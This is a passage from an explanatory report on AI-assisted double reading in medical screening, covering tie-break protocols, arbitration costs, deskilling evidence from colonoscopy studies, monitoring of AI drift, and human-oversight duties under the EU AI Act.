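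Second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues see this as a sign that radiologists examine an AI's marks more critically. But the AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcium deposits, which are usually easy to identify, but only 21% of those on benign masses. In half of the cases, second readers also didn't know whether the first reading came from the AI, so they couldn't have deliberately distrusted it.

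Knowing who had made the marks did help second readers correct the first reader's errors. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they didn't. Hospitals can provide this information at no cost. However, the study had only four second readers and an unusually high share of cancers among its cases, so the size of the benefit in an ordinary clinic is uncertain.

The results extend the English finding that second readers tend to follow the first reader's decision to recall a patient when they can see it. A hospital that wants two independent readings should hide the first reader's marks until the second reader has answered, whether the first reader is a person or an AI.

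### An AI first reader for eye photographs

Screening for eye disease also uses double reading, and the tie-break protocol suits it well. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) applied the protocol to 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul and compared it with standard double reading, in which two specialists read each photograph and a third breaks ties. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

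The photographs covered age-related macular degeneration (which damages central vision), diabetic retinopathy, and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the eye). The table gives ranges because the results depended on which specialist was chosen.

| | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy | Vein occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists disagree | 5.7–10.3% | 0.9–1.7% | 0.2–0.3% |
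| AI and specialist disagree | 6.8–11.2% | 1.8–2.3% | 7.3% |
| Human readings, standard | 2.06–2.10 | 2.01–2.02 | 2.00 |
| Human readings, with AI | 1.07–1.11 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Sensitivity, standard | 84.5% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Sensitivity, with AI | 84.2–95.0% | 95.9–96.8% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Specificity, standard | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Specificity, with AI | at least 97.8% | at least 99.9% | 100.0% |

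The protocol cut human readings by 46% to 49%. Accuracy did not change significantly for diabetic retinopathy or vein occlusion. The specialists often disagreed on macular degeneration, and the result there depended on which two worked with the AI. Two of the three pairs found significantly more disease than standard double reading and one found about the same, but all three raised more false alarms.

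Human arbitration was much better at removing the AI's false alarms than at recovering the cases it missed. For diabetic retinopathy, it removed at least 65 of 72 false alarms but recovered at most 20 of 37 missed cases. At least one of the two specialists had also judged each of the remaining missed cases clear.

Baek and colleagues simulated the arbitration from answers the specialists had already recorded, so nobody reconsidered a disputed photograph. The same three specialists also helped set the "true" answers. If all three agreed at first, their answer counted as correct, so the AI could never be right against all of them. This favours standard double reading, especially on specificity. The researchers also left out photographs too ambiguous for a firm diagnosis, which would probably have caused more disagreements than most.

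### How arbitration uses up the saving

An AI that replaces one of two readers saves one reading on every case but may create more disagreements. Let α be the share of cases on which the AI and a person disagree, β the share on which two people disagree, and k the number of people who take part in arbitration. Then

- human readings per case with two people first = 2 + βk
- human readings per case with an AI and one person first = 1 + αk
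- readings saved per case = 1 − (α − β)k

Baek and colleagues set k to 1 in the first two formulas, but many screening programmes use larger groups. In PRAIM, at least three radiologists discussed the mammograms of 11% of women, which adds on average a third of a reading per woman to the original two.

Disputed cases also take longer to read than ordinary ones. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms labelled "normal" and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 women. Each first reading takes one minute, and arbitrating a case takes two radiologists three minutes each. In standard double reading, two radiologists disagree on 5% of cases, so the total is 2,100 readings and 2,300 minutes.

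| AI and radiologist disagree | Human readings | Readings saved | Human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,100 | 48% | 1,300 min | 43% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 43% | 1,600 min | 30% |
| 20% | 1,400 | 33% | 2,200 min | 4% |
| 30% | 1,600 | 24% | 2,800 min | −22% |

At 20% disagreement, the hospital still does a third fewer readings but saves hardly any time. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers disagreed with the AI on about 20% of breasts, even though they could see its marks. That study included many cancers, so the figure is a poor estimate for ordinary screening, but an AI with a specificity of 71.5% would lead to many disagreements in any setting.

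MASAI avoided much of this extra work because a disagreement between the AI and the radiologist did not automatically trigger another reading. For most women, the single radiologist decided whether to ask for a meeting. The second-reader group in EDITH will send every disagreement to arbitration, so the amount of work it saves depends more on the AI's threshold.

Raising the threshold would reduce disputes, but some disputes uncover additional disease. The safety net in PRAIM produced 2,233 alerts and 204 confirmed cancers. At 99 seconds each, the alerts would have taken about 18 minutes of reading time per cancer, before any discussion. Disputes over vein occlusion in the Seoul photographs were much less productive. The AI raised 492 false alarms, and the protocol found between one and four more cases than standard double reading. A hospital can tell whether its disputes are productive by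 recording how many arbitrations end in a confirmed diagnosis that the first reader had missed.

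## What can undo a protocol in long-term use

A protocol's accuracy depends on the people, the AI and the cases, all of which can change after a hospital chooses the protocol. Readers may lose skill or pick up the AI's mistakes, and a new scanner or software version may change how well the AI performs.

### Loss of skill

People who work with an AI may get worse at working without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) compares the quality of people's unaided decisions after a period of AI use with what it would have been if they had never used the AI. Nobody can observe the second quantity directly, and in a simple before-and-after comparison, a change in patients or staffing can look like a loss of skill.

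The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a before-and-after comparison at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the roughly three months before and after the AI was introduced.

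| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). A hospital that compared only its AI days with its non-AI days would have concluded that the AI helped, although detection with it was no better than before the AI was introduced. Screening trials in which radiologists alternate between reading with and without AI, as they did in MASAI, could overstate the benefit of AI in the same way if using it makes radiologists worse at reading without it.

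The Polish study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random.

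*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20%, about the same proportion as the main measure, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but they were so rare that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about half.

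A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%, but their rates in the first and last phases were about the same after adjustment for differences between patients. They were also gaining practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

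Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured detection after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The Polish effect may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention rather than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists. In colonoscopies without AI, strong detectors kept improving, and weaker ones showed no significant change.

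AI can also teach. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had full AI assistance on 15 cancer cases were 87.7% accurate on later cases without it, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had it. But in the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they kept doing than to how often they asked for help. Both experiments were short, so they are better evidence about learning a new task than about losing an old skill.

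### Keeping people in practice

People make an unaided judgment on every case they read under a tie-break or human-first advice, but on none under AI-first advice. Routing gives people fewer cases and removes the easy ones, and they judge the rest unaided only if the system hides the AI's assessment.

Nobody has shown that the protocols with unaided judgments preserve skill. The ratings in *Five Degrees of Separation* were the researchers' opinions. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes, but has not run, a randomised test in which fact-checkers practise with the AI's verdict first, with their own judgment first, or without AI, and later judge new claims unaided.

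Unaided practice may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, yet detection fell in those procedures. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. That expectation could also affect the first reader in a tie-break, who never sees the AI's answer but knows that the AI will check the same scan. Any protocol that saves readings also gives people less practice. In MASAI, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, so if a programme kept all its radiologists, each would read far fewer mammograms.

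A hospital can respond by scheduling regular sessions in which readers work without AI on cases with known outcomes, then telling them how they did. The scores would show a decline whatever its cause, although people may concentrate harder when they know it is a test. Trainees need more protection, since they may never acquire the skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that ultrasound courses keep teaching unaided scanning, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers.

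Feedback on how people use the AI may help too. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants let a language model answer less often when they saw what their recent use meant for their own practice. It was still difficult to make them better at the task than people who had never had AI.

### When readers pick up the AI's errors

Voting and tie-breaks work because people and the AI make different mistakes. That advantage shrinks if the readers also consult their own AI. Suppose readers and the protocol's AI are each 80% accurate, with independent errors. The readers then start using a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the protocol's AI, and each reader copies the chatbot's answer on a random share of cases.

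| Cases on which each reader copies | Reader's accuracy | Tie-break accuracy | Human readings per case | Errors nobody rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 | 4.0% |
| 30% | 80% | 84.7% | 1.22 | 8.8% |
| 60% | 80% | 81.5% | 1.13 | 13.6% |
| All | 80% | 80.0% | 1.00 | 20.0% |

A hospital that checked each reader's accuracy would see no change, because that accuracy stays at 80%. Copying can also weaken a vote among three people, even though the protocol officially involves no AI. If each person copies the chatbot on 30% of cases, the vote's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 87.5%.

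Using a different company's model may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. This figure probably overstates the shared blind spots, as on ForecastBench, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

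Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasts had moved towards those of the models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions open at the time, the crowd's forecasts did move closer to the models', but this was accounted for by their movement towards the true outcome. The remaining influence was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The result is also weak evidence about forecasters today, because the study compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people can have been using a chatbot for forecasting.

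An experiment by Vicente and colleagues, described in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence that people absorb an AI's mistakes. Medical trainees who had received advice from an AI with a systematic bias later repeated the bias in decisions they made alone, though they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right.

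In human-first advice, recording the reader's answer first keeps it independent of the AI's answer on that case, but not of what the reader has learned from the AI on hundreds of earlier cases. A tie-break gives readers less opportunity to learn how the AI tends to answer, because they never see its answers. The tie-break can still fail if readers use other AI tools, which is probably a greater risk for online fact-checkers than for radiologists at a hospital workstation.

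An organisation can ask readers to record an answer before they consult any AI, and to note when they have used one. It should also keep measuring how often people and the AI make the same errors, because that rate may change after the pilot.

### When the cases or the AI change

A new scanner can shift all of an AI's scores upwards, so that a threshold chosen to flag 5% of scans flags 10% instead. A hospital that begins serving older patients will see more disease. A software update can change the AI's errors even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Under routing, such changes can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody reads the cases that the AI decides.

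An improvement in the AI can also make a protocol obsolete. If people are 80% accurate and err independently, and a new version of the AI is 97% accurate, a tie-break protocol would be right only 95% of the time. The hospital would then be paying for second readings and getting less accurate results than the AI gives alone.

Staff can watch for warning signs without extra human readings by tracking the share of cases the AI flags, the distribution of its scores and how often readers disagree with it. A change in these figures doesn't establish whether decisions have become worse. To find that out, the hospital has to give a random sample of cases to readers who can't see the AI's answer or a colleague's.

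In the earlier routing example, the AI alone decided the scans on which it was 99% confident, and radiologists would have got 94% of those right. Suppose there are 10,000 such scans a year and a new scanner lowers the AI's accuracy on them from 99% to 95%. If the AI's and radiologists' errors are independent, radiologists who read the scans without seeing the AI's answers would then disagree with it on 10.4% of them instead of 6.9%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 460 such readings.

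| Share of scans sampled | Blind readings a year | Time to collect 460 | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 2.3 years | 920 |
| 5% | 500 | 11 months | 370 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3 months | 90 |

Sampling 5% of the scans uses up only a twentieth of the readings that routing saved, but it lets the fault continue for almost a year. Sampling heavily for a few months after any change in equipment, software or patients, and lightly the rest of the time, makes sense. Each disagreement also needs another reading, or a known outcome, to show which judgment was right.

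Monitoring requires far larger samples when a disease is rare. Detecting a fall in a reader's or AI's sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 140 cancers. At the English cancer rate of 0.86%, a random sample would have to include about 16,000 women. A screening programme can sample more of the high-scoring cases and reweight the results, but to learn what everyone missed it still needs interval cancers, which take years to appear.

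*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an OpenAI-funded study of 15 clinics in Nairobi, shows what close monitoring involves. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, used a language model to check clinicians' entries in the patient record and warn them of possible mistakes. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", checking their entries without showing them anything.

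After a month, managers found that clinicians who saw the warnings left serious ones unresolved only slightly less often than the shadow group, who didn't see them. Without that comparison, managers could not have known how little the tool was achieving. They coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the rate of unresolved warnings then fell substantially. Staff who watched clinicians at work also discovered that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which had not happened in testing.

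The share of visits the model flagged fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which the researchers interpreted as learning. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model wouldn't flag. To judge the quality of care, 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had had the tool. If each rating took ten minutes, the work took more than 900 hours, and few clinics could repeat it every few months.

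Shadow mode also reduces the work of checking a software update. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same cases and have people read only those on which they differ. If the versions differ on 300 of 10,000 cases, reading the other 9,700 would add nothing to the comparison of their accuracy.

### Who answers for a decision

Under either form of advice, one identifiable person makes the decision, knowing the AI's answer. A tie-break can split the decision between two people who never discuss the case. If the first doctor and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis, that doctor has at least reached it independently. When the AI decides alone, no reader has judged the case. The hospital made the decision when it ruled that scans with such a score need no reader, so it would be unfair to blame whichever radiologist was on duty.

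Holding people responsible can also change how they judge. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the AI researcher Allan Tucker suggests that a doctor may find it safer to agree with the AI than to risk having to defend a mistaken decision to overrule it. A protocol that hides the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to their own removes some of that pressure. Under any protocol, the hospital should record who judged the case, what they could see, and which AI version and threshold applied. Without those details, it can't tell afterwards whether the person, the software or the rule was at fault.

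### The European duty of human oversight

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

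The article does not require a person to decide every case. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A routing protocol could therefore plausibly comply if someone monitors the AI and can take cases back from it and shut it down, though other laws may require a doctor's decision. The article also does not settle who is liable for a mistake. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions.

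The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The act's explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

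This is an AND rule, since a match stands only if the AI reports it and both people confirm it. Suppose a system reports 100 matches, of which 10 are correct, and each checker confirms 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones. One checker would leave 9 correct and 9 false matches. A second, independent checker would reduce the false matches to about 1 and the correct ones to about 8. But if the second checker copies the first, all 9 false matches remain. The article requires the two to verify "separately", but does not explicitly forbid the second from seeing the first's answer. An organisation that wants the protection of a second check should hide the first checker's answer from the second.

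None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards and guidelines were not ready. According to the law firm Cobalt, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The biometric check falls under the earlier date, and most of the medical AI in the studies above would fall under the later one.

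### Should a person have to decide?

A person who decides each case provides accountability and some protection against unexpected failures, and can explain the decision to the patient. Tucker adds that an unsupervised, biased AI could repeat the same mistake on a massive scale. Requiring human decisions also keeps a workforce that can take over when the software fails, provided the workers retain their skills.

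The argument against requiring a human decision is that it can be worse than the AI's. The AI alone was more accurate than the tie-break in all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets. In the fact-checking study, letting people decide everything with GPT-5.6 Sol's advice would have led to an estimated 34 more wrong answers per 1,000 than using Sol alone. If those answers were diagnoses, the extra errors would harm patients the rule was meant to protect. People may also come to approve whatever the AI suggests, which adds work without adding a second judgment.

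The case for requiring a human decision is strongest when one kind of error is much worse than the other and people can recognise the worse one, as with a false face match that could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The case is weaker when misses and false alarms both do serious harm and the AI makes fewer of each than people do. Regular blind readings by people with the authority to take cases back from the AI may then protect patients better than having a person sign off every case.
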